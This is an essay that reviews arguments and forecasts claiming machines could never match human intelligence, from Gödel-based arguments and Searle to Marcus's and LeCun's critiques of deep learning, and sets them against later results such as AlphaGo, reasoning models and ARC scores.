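He argued against machine translation roughly as follows. A computer can tell marks apart only by their form. A translation has to mean the same as the original, and sentences with quite different forms can have the same meaning. A computer could therefore translate only if somebody first reduced meaning to form, and nobody knew how to do that.

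The word "only" is the weak point in Taube's argument, because form can be evidence of meaning. IBM's 1988 program learned to translate from the forms of words in paired sentences alone, without anyone first defining sameness of meaning. Taube's claim has failed if "translate" means producing a text that a reader can use, but if it means translating with understanding, a machine's translations could satisfy every reader without proving him wrong.

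Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, focuses more on Taube's complaint about evidence. Taube's main example was the General Problem Solver, with which Newell and Simon hoped to imitate how people solve many kinds of problems. He thought their claims went far beyond the program's results on tidy problems, and he drew a parallel with astrology. When scientists accept explanations merely because nothing forbids them, he wrote, "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition". That is a fair criticism of some early optimists, such as Minsky with his open-ended bet on the IBM 704, but it isn't a forecast that AI would fail, since a field can exaggerate for decades and still reach its goal.

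### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For a system $F$, he constructed a sentence $G$ that is true exactly when $F$ has no proof of $G$. If $F$ proved $G$, it could also prove that a proof of $G$ exists, because $F$ can check proofs. That would amount to proving $G$ false, so $F$ would contradict itself. So if $F$ is consistent, it has no proof of $G$, and $G$ is true.

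Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961:

1. A machine that does mathematics follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system $F$.
2. If $F$ is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot prove $G$.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that $G$ is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and since the same goes for any machine, no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

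The philosopher Hilary Putnam had answered an earlier version of this argument the year before. What the person sees is that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove that too:

$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G.$$

$F$ cannot prove $\mathrm{Con}(F)$, the statement that $F$ is consistent. But people often can't tell whether a very complicated system is consistent either. Gottlob Frege believed that his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction. Computers can also follow Gödel's reasoning. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar used a theorem-proving program to check a complete proof of Gödel's theorem.

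Armstrong and colleagues find that the first step tacitly assumes that a real program behaves more like a perfect logician than like a person. People believe contradictory things and get by. A program can do the same, because the rules its hardware follows are different from the statements it makes. An LLM can multiply its weights correctly every time and still get an algebra question wrong. Gödel's theorem covers systems that never assert anything false about arithmetic, but most programs that talk about mathematics sometimes do.

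The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and made it more careful in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He asked whether mathematicians could be using some program $A$ to find out which computations run for ever. All the programs that take a single number as input can be numbered. Given $q$ and $n$, $A$ is meant to stop only if program $q$ never stops on input $n$. If $A$ is always given the same number twice, it becomes a program with one input, so it is on the list, say at number $k$. Running $A$ on $k$ and $k$ is then the same computation as running program $k$ on $k$. If this computation stops, $A$ has made a mistake, because it was meant to stop only if the computation never stops. So if $A$ makes no mistakes, the computation runs for ever, and $A$ never shows that it does. Yet anyone who knows that $A$ makes no mistakes can work out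 that the computation runs for ever.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use any program that they could know to be free of error. This leaves open that they use a program whose reliability they can't establish, or one that sometimes makes errors. He found both possibilities implausible, but most logicians who replied to him disagreed. Penrose also suggested that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate, perhaps a quantum effect in the protein tubes inside neurons. He allowed that a device built to use the same physics might also understand, so he did not rule out every possible machine.

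The argument rules out a program that is both provably reliable and able to settle every question that mathematicians can settle, a limit that would make little noticeable difference to a user. A program could still be much better than mathematicians at the problems they set one another. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

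Penrose did offer one example of poor performance, a chess position he printed in 1994 in which a wall of pawns protects White from much stronger forces. Deep Thought, then one of the best programs, captured a rook with a pawn, which broke the wall and lost the game. Penrose took this as a sign that the program understood nothing. He may have been right, but its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997.

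### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith gave a newer argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form a computer could run. Computers can run only mathematical models, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will equal human intelligence. They apply the argument to machine learning too. A complex system keeps changing, they say, so examples from its past do not represent its future and give a program that learns from them nothing stable to learn.

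Few people would deny that the brain is a complex system, but it is doubtful that a machine must model the brain to match its abilities. Chaos stops forecasters from predicting the weather on a particular day two months ahead, yet a computer model of the atmosphere will produce realistic storms for that month. Similarly, a program can say something sensible without predicting what a certain person would say next. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without modelling his brain.

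Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chess, unlike conversation, is a closed world with fixed rules. In a 2019 paper they argued that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality". They said the learned models that had worked for translation could not be extended to dialogue. Their argument sets a limit on what machines can do, so conversation is a fair test of it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in 2025. Their judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then guessed which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

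Landgrebe and Smith had expected machines to manage dialogue only in very restricted settings, but a five-minute chat on any subject the judge likes is not very restricted. Such a chat is far from full generality, and people can still find conversations, especially long ones, that LLMs handle badly. Even so, later events have counted against Landgrebe and Smith's argument more than any other in this group, partly because it was clear enough to test.

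### The intractability proof and Guerzhoy's reply

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a human-like program exists in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody could find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data are perfect samples of situations and of what people do in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The only limit is on the size of the program. For a situation $s$, let $B_s$ be the behaviours that people might show, out of a set $B$ of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia's program $A$ succeeds if

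$$p_n - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n),$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that $A$ responds to a random situation of $n$ bits with something that people might do in it. The fraction is the score from guessing at random. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, it is 1 per cent, and the program must do slightly better than that. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. She is also allowed to fail most of the time, as long as her chance of success does not shrink faster than that either.

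The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022, so most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve it. The solver receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than random guessing. The solver must determine which is true.

Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the best resulting program on new strings. That program must beat chance if a perfect program exists, and will not if none exists. The test would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is assumed to be impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

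Van Rooij and her co-authors say that no system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language. They argue that building the parts separately and joining them would not help, because that would also be a fast way to build the whole, which they say is impossible. They call existing systems "decoys" and say that, however much these improve, they will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

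In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found the gap in the proof. The proof needs a learning method that works on whatever strings and labels the puzzle supplies, but human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. For example, nearly all recorded human chess moves obey the rules of chess. A method might work on data from people but fail on Hirahara's strings, and so not help with the puzzle. If the theorem is instead about every distribution that a fast program can sample from, it means that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples, which Leslie Valiant had established in 1984.

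Guerzhoy shows that every step of the argument still goes through if "human behaviour" is replaced with the labels of ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Yet neural networks have classified those photographs well since 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that no program could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Similarly, neural networks have great trouble learning the parity of a hidden set of bits, but they have still learned to recognise faces.

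Guerzhoy thinks repairing the proof would take a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that this distribution in particular is hard to learn. It gives such an argument only limited support that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble a message so that nobody can recover the method from the results, because people generally need pen and paper for this. Learning becomes easier if the data include their working, and the task is rather artificial if they don't. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some kinds of answer, because the right bias can make a problem easy even when a blind search would be hopeless. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour can be learned.

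His reply seems decisive against the published proof. The theorem also sets a low standard for success, beating random guessing, which is another reason to doubt that it describes real data. Almost any string of letters a chatbot could produce when asked for the capital of France would be something no person would say, yet it answers "Paris". Van Rooij and colleagues are right that careful tests reveal many differences between LLMs and people, but a system with those differences can still do far better than random guessing. Strictly, success on situations of one size cannot refute a theorem about what happens as the size grows. But if the theorem did apply to human data, one would expect the learned programs to fall back towards chance as situations got longer, and there is no sign that they do.

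Van Rooij and Guest (2026) continue the criticism in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, where they warn psychologists against using AI in place of theory. The paper's press release, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, includes the claim that AI-based research "will never be an adequate substitute for understanding and replicating human thought". The claim is mainly about what scientists can learn from AI models, so a very capable model would not refute it.

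### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle devoted a 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, to whether a program can understand. He was responding to some researchers' claim that programs such as Roger Schank's, which answered questions about stories, literally understood the stories. If told that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it.

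Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook and uses it to pass back answers in Chinese. With a good enough rulebook, the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

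Many critics answered that the man is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outside the room, and would still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the dispute does not affect forecasts of what machines will be able to do, because both sides assume that the machine answers perfectly. Searle's argument depends on that assumption, so a machine that spoke flawless Chinese would fit his argument rather than refute it. He also said that he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

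Searle's Chinese Room argument does not predict that AI will stall, so it is a mistake to list him among the sceptics whom progress has refuted. Armstrong and colleagues draw a forecast about symbolic AI from the intuitions behind his paper, but they accept that most readers think the argument itself has no testable consequences.

Others have long held similar views. Wolfe Mays, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), pointed out that by "machine" people usually mean something without consciousness or a private life. On that definition, no invention could make a machine think. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, observed that most people expect that computers will never really think, even though most also agree that computers do many things that would require thought in a person.

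### The Lighthill report

Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had worked mostly on fluids, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. He divided the field into advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and work meant to connect the two, chiefly building robots. He expected the first two to keep progressing as parts of engineering and biology respectively. He saw little future for the connecting work and doubted that AI was a single subject.

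Lighthill blamed AI's disappointments mostly on the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot can take any of 10 actions at each step and needs a plan of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans, and a computer checking a million a second would take about three million years to check them all. Rules of thumb can reduce the number, but Lighthill observed that the ones that worked relied on human knowledge of a particular subject. He therefore thought that programs for narrow jobs could succeed and general-purpose ones could not. McCarthy replied in a review the next year that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and had made it one of their main problems.

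Lighthill was also responding to letters in which respected scientists forecast an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He advised readers to compare such letters with the promises of earlier decades. His report covered about twenty-five years of work, and his doubts held up well over the next twenty-five. Nobody built a general-purpose robot, and the commercial successes were mostly expert systems, which did narrow jobs.

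His reasons do not support much more than that. The combinatorial explosion leaves too many possibilities for a program that tries them more or less blindly, but a program can also learn which ones are worth trying. A position in the board game go has around 250 legal moves, far more than in chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks trained on millions of positions to pick out a few promising moves and judge where they led, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lighthill's forecast is best read as being about general methods that rely on search, although he applied it to general-purpose machines of any kind.

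According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as its basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. As with ALPAC, this makes the later record weaker evidence for the forecast, but here the effect was mostly confined to one country. Muehlhauser also quotes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" for the field.

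### Forecasts with a date

In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence, and he published the results the next year. One question was when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent chose 20 years or less, 32 per cent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent chose more than 50.

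About three-quarters of the group expected to wait more than 20 years from 1972, which meant forecasting that no approach would reach adult human level by 1992. They were right. The 42 per cent who expected to wait more than 50 years were also right by most definitions, since few people would say that a computer had the general intelligence of an adult in 2022. Nobody asked how confident they were, and some who chose "more than 50 years" presumably meant never. Even so, the people closest to the work were less optimistic than their reputation suggests. Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey of experts until 2005.

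Some other forecasts of this kind also held. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became an important funder of computing, reported in 1960 that a group studying the Air Force's future research problems did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He hoped that people and computers would work in partnership before machines took over, a period that might last 15 years but could be "10 or 500".

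The optimists' dates show how easy it was to be right by saying "not yet". In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 for machines that would set off an explosive growth of science. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Someone who simply denied each of these forecasts would have been right every time without any theory of what machines can do in principle, because the machines of the day were a long way from the target.

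In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time. Deep Thought beat him four games to nil in 1989, so he would have lost a bet that no computer would ever beat him.

A forecaster who gives a date for success can still be wrong by setting it too far away. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times*, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." AlphaGo did it 19 years later. Hut had good evidence that the programs of 1997 were weak, and he thought a reasonably intelligent person could beat them all after a few months' practice. But a hundred years left plenty of time for someone to find a new approach.

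### Feats that no machine would ever perform

Some claims without a date were about a single, checkable feat. Chess attracted most of them.

| Forecaster | Words | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Edgar Allan Poe, 1836 | A chess-playing automaton must be "regulated by mind, and by nothing else" | Leonardo Torres Quevedo's machine of 1912 won a simple endgame without help |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Programs that can beat anyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess players" | Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997 |
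| Garry Kasparov, 1989 | "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" | He lost a fast game in 1994, a full-length game in 1996 and a match in 1997 |

Poe was writing about the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton, and he was right that a man was hiding inside it. But he also thought he could prove this without looking. He argued that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last, because nobody knows how the opponent will reply. He overlooked that a machine could have a rule for choosing a move in any position.

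In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter predicted that no mere chess program could become champion. He expected a program that could beat everyone to be generally intelligent, and joked that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The first AI researchers were more optimistic. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have got to the core of human intellectual behaviour, so they concluded that a chess champion would bring general intelligence with it. Dreyfus also thought that chess needed a human kind of insight. All of them overestimated how much of human intelligence the game requires.

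Kasparov made his remark to a French games magazine. In the same answer he asked whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview in place of the journalist. Machines have since at least written poetry and conducted interviews. In 2025 Anthropic, an AI company, used a version of its chatbot to interview 1,250 professionals about their work.

Other claims of this sort have lasted because of their wording. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. A 1977 article in the hobbyist magazine *Creative Computing*, drawn largely from the book *The Thinking Computer*, accepts that this is literally true, since a computer always does exactly what its instructions dictate. But Arthur Samuel reported in 1959 that his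 checkers program had learned to play better than he could. He knew how to order it to learn, but not how to order it to play that well. Whether the program originated anything depends on whether Samuel's instructions to learn count as instructions to play the moves it found.

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". In a study published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-experts to distinguish poems by famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations. The participants were right about 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Convincing sonnets alone could not meet Jefferson's condition, because it concerned why the machine wrote them.

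## Predictions about deep learning and large language models

Forecasts that deep learning would stall are harder to judge than forecasts about perceptrons or hand-built grammars, because deep learning is still changing. Most of the forecasters think machines could match people by another route. They usually predict that deep learning will fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people can. There is no agreed test for AGI, so claims about narrower abilities are easier to check.

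### Marcus's ten limits

Deep learning had led the field for about five years when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, wrote in *Deep Learning* (2018) that it "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits, including that deep learning needed huge amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations and could not tell causes from correlations. He concluded that it would need to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. This forecast has no date and applies only to deep learning used alone. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so most of the list describes deep learning as it was in 2018.

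Marcus traced many of the problems to a limitation he had found in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, showed them only even numbers and then tested them on odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a trained network output 14 (1110). This happened because backpropagation changes each weight in the first layer in proportion to the input that the weight carries. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the weights leading from the last input never changed, and the last output unit learned to stay off. Adding hidden units and layers made no difference. Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their examples but cannot go beyond them.

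In one passage of the 2018 paper, Marcus went further than "thus far" and wrote that common-sense reasoning essentially lay outside the scope of deep learning. His sample questions included whether a polyester shirt would do for a salad and whether pushing a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. LLMs now answer such questions easily. He also doubted that deep learning could learn a concept from a definition, and invented the word "schmister", for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, to show how easily people do it. Two years later, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, and it used the words correctly in new sentences.

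Other limits on the list remain. Engineers can't use a large network's weights to work out most of what it has learned, and its answers can't be fully trusted. But systems can become more capable anyway, so these limits were not evidence in 2018 that progress was about to end.

### The tests of GPT-2

In January 2020 Marcus published his tests of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Marcus gave it the start of a passage and let it continue. When the passage put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24 cookies. It continued "I grew up in Rome" with speaking fluent Italian, but continued a similar passage about Mykonos with speaking fluent Creole. On a small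 benchmark that Marcus had put together, it was right about 20.6 per cent of the time.

He praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to stay on a topic, but argued that predicting the next word is different from working out what has happened. He said that decades of work on such systems and a great deal of money had left the problems "more or less the same as they ever were", and he thought it was time to invest in different approaches.

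The tests were fair, and GPT-2 failed them, but one model's failures were weak evidence about the whole approach. Scott Alexander described the pattern that followed in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A critic shows that a new model fails some trivial task and says that the task takes real intelligence. Then somebody builds a bigger model of the same sort that does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. A later post on the blog reported that newer versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that the chance of a right answer to any given example had gone up, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

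Both could be right, because a program can answer nearly every question about cookies correctly and still lack something that would make it reliable. But if the underlying problem shows up only as errors, and the errors keep getting rarer, it becomes hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus's best-known forecast came out on 10 March 2022 as *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus, a science magazine. Its main target was scaling, the strategy of making the same kind of model bigger. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. With enough data and training, it follows

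$$L \propto N^{-0.076},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $L$ measures the error. Doubling the model cuts the error by about 5 per cent, and making it ten times larger cuts it by about 16 per cent. The returns therefore diminish even when the law holds perfectly. The optimists were betting that small improvements in prediction would keep bringing new abilities.

Marcus had two objections to this. He argued that predicting words was not the same as comprehension, so the prediction error could keep falling without comprehension improving. He also argued that the scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He claimed that scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He recommended hybrids of neural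 networks and symbol manipulation, also called neurosymbolic AI. His evidence included a contest at the end of 2021 in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one.

Marcus's specific claim about reasoning soon looked wrong. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and a version of GPT-3 trained for the task solved about a third of them. GPT-4 solved 92 per cent in March 2023. He had a better case on truthfulness and toxicity. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, which it had trained further on human judgements, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Size alone was therefore not giving people what they wanted, but the smaller model's improvement came from further deep learning, without any symbolic component.

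Marcus has graded the article several times. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he went through it claim by claim, marked nearly everything "still true" or "pending", and said he would only update the examples and slightly soften the title. Some of the marks were generous. He wrote that driverless cars had no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. Early in 2025 he conceded that the article had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports, might work. In late 2025, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he wrote of the idea that scaling would lead all the way to AGI, "I said it would never work. It didn't."

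In May 2026 Marcus (2026) complained on X that people misremember the article. He wrote that it was about pure scaling of LLMs falling short of AGI and the need for symbolic tools, not about AI's upper limits. That is a fair account of much of the article, but it omits the claim that returns were perhaps already diminishing in 2022. Marcus had presented that claim as his contribution, telling the interviewer in Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’* that he had coined the phrase in that essay and that everybody had dismissed him at the time. Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule of judging forecasts by the words as first published, the article made two. The forecast about AGI is still open, and the one about 2022 was at least two years too early and perhaps wrong.

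### Sutskever and the end of pretraining

The doubts spread at the end of 2024, partly because of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2019 he had told *The New Yorker* that GPT-2 would do amazing things if somebody gave it the computing power and the data. In December 2024 he said at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Pretraining is the stage in which an LLM learns to predict a vast collection of text. He argued that computers keep getting faster but data, which he compared to fossil fuel, is limited, because there is only one internet and the laboratories had used most of it.

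This forecast covers only one stage in the making of an LLM and gives no date. Sutskever named possible successors in the same talk, including models that use more computation on each answer, so he was not predicting that AI would stall.

Reports about new models at the time seemed to support Sutskever's prediction. In 2025 Marcus's *How to Rethink A.I.* in The New York Times pointed out that xAI's Grok 4 had received 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was only moderately better. But in November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, attributed much of the jump to Gemini 3 to better pretraining and saw "no walls in sight". Laboratories still pretrain their models, but pretraining now gets a smaller share of the credit for progress, which may be all that Sutskever meant by "as we know it".

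In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey for its panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who replied, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities.

The question asked only about scaling up current approaches, so this result doesn't show that most researchers expect AI to stall, though people have quoted it as evidence that they do. Even somebody who expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2028 should have answered "very unlikely". The question gave no date, and respondents had to decide whether the first reasoning models, then a few months old, were a current approach or the start of a new one. The forecast is therefore paradigm-bound, but the paradigm differed between respondents, and no event short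 of AGI can settle it.

### LeCun on LLMs

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from within deep learning but not from LLMs, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

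LeCun made his most testable claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, and that a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Anyone can test this by asking a model, and within about a year ChatGPT and then GPT-4 were answering such questions correctly. Like Bar-Hillel's claim about the box in the pen, LeCun's failed because text contains a great deal of indirect evidence about how objects behave.

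In 2023 he added a mathematical argument. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off the right track. Then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still right is

$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has about one chance in 23,000. LeCun concluded that such models were doomed, since no amount of training would bring $e$ to zero.

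The formula assumes that an answer can never get back on track. Suppose instead that a model which has gone wrong has a probability $r$ of noticing and correcting the mistake at each token. In the long run the fraction of the time it spends on the right track is

$$\frac{r}{r+e},$$

which doesn't depend on the length at all. With $e$ at 1 per cent and $r$ at 5 per cent it is 83 per cent. Reasoning models do go back and correct themselves, often many times in one answer. If they could not, getting half of their answers right over 10,000 tokens would require an $e$ of about 0.007 per cent.

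LeCun also argues that LLMs learn from too little data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as an LLM reads, so he thinks machines must learn from something like video. He proposes "world models" that predict how an abstract description of a scene will change, and he left Meta to found a company that builds them. Even if his estimate is right, people who are blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence on far less data, so volume can't be what LLMs lack.

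At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that the LLM approach would last another three to five years. Within five years, he said, nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. The forecast is unusual in having a deadline, January 2030. In September 2026 the French business magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not regard LLMs as a viable route to human-level intelligence.

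### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Critics of LLMs argued mostly from failures they had observed, while mathematicians proved a limit that closely parallels the one proved in 1969. A transformer that must answer after one pass through its fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A network of threshold units can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of units that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Rosenblatt used the same threshold units, so the 2020s theorem means roughly that a transformer answering in one pass is no stronger than a many-layered perceptron.

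The class includes parity, so it is larger than it may sound. But it probably excludes many tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last. One example is working out where a ball hidden under one of five cups ends up, given a list of swaps between pairs of cups. If there are only four cups, threshold units can find the answer in a fixed number of layers. With five, the problem is as hard as any that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and most theorists believe that a fixed number of layers isn't enough.

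Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what changes if the transformer can write intermediate steps and read them back before it answers. This makes the ball game easy. Suppose the ball starts under cup 3 and the swaps are 3 with 5, 1 with 2, and 5 with 2. The transformer writes the ball's position after each swap: "5", "5", "2". To write each number, it needs only the ball's previous position and one swap.

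How far the limit moves depends on the number of steps. For an input of length $n$ they found the following.

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | At most a little more, and no known problem where it helps |
| In proportion to $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups |
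| In proportion to $n^2$ | Also whether a route exists between two points of a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a time |

They proved the results in the last rows by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one step for each step of the machine. The machine reads and writes on a tape, so the transformer must recall what it last wrote at the current place on the tape. Attention can average the moves written so far, which at step $i$ gives the position $x$ divided by $i$, so two visits to the same place at different steps produce different numbers. The transformer therefore keeps the pair $(x/i,\, 1/i)$, which points in the same direction as $(x, 1)$ whatever $i$ is. Transformers contain an operation that rescales vectors to a standard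 length, leaving only the direction, so two visits give the same result exactly when their positions are the same.

The limit on one-pass transformers holds for numbers of limited precision, and the claim that it rules out the five cups depends on unproved conjectures, whereas Minsky and Papert's theorem needed none. The positive results use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network. They show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect a very large number of steps to be impractical to run. Li and colleagues reached a similar positive result under different assumptions. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

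The way around the 1969 theorem on perceptrons was to add a layer of hidden units that learn, but nobody knew how to train it. For LLMs, the way around the proven limit was to write out intermediate steps. LLMs had already learned to write some steps from human examples, but they did it badly on long problems. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model to get much of its ability from training on the steps. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times, and reinforcement learning makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This training method came about one year after the proof, compared with seventeen years for perceptrons. Minsky and Papert had judged that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what LLMs would gain from written steps.

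### The ARC puzzles

Reasoning models were soon tested on ARC, a set of puzzles that LLMs were famous for failing. François Chollet, then at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a program learns a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

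GPT-3 solved none of the ARC tasks in 2020, and by mid-2024 GPT-4o had reached about 5 per cent. That year Chollet called LLMs an off-ramp on the way to AGI and recommended combining deep learning with a search through possible programs. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. On that set, o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

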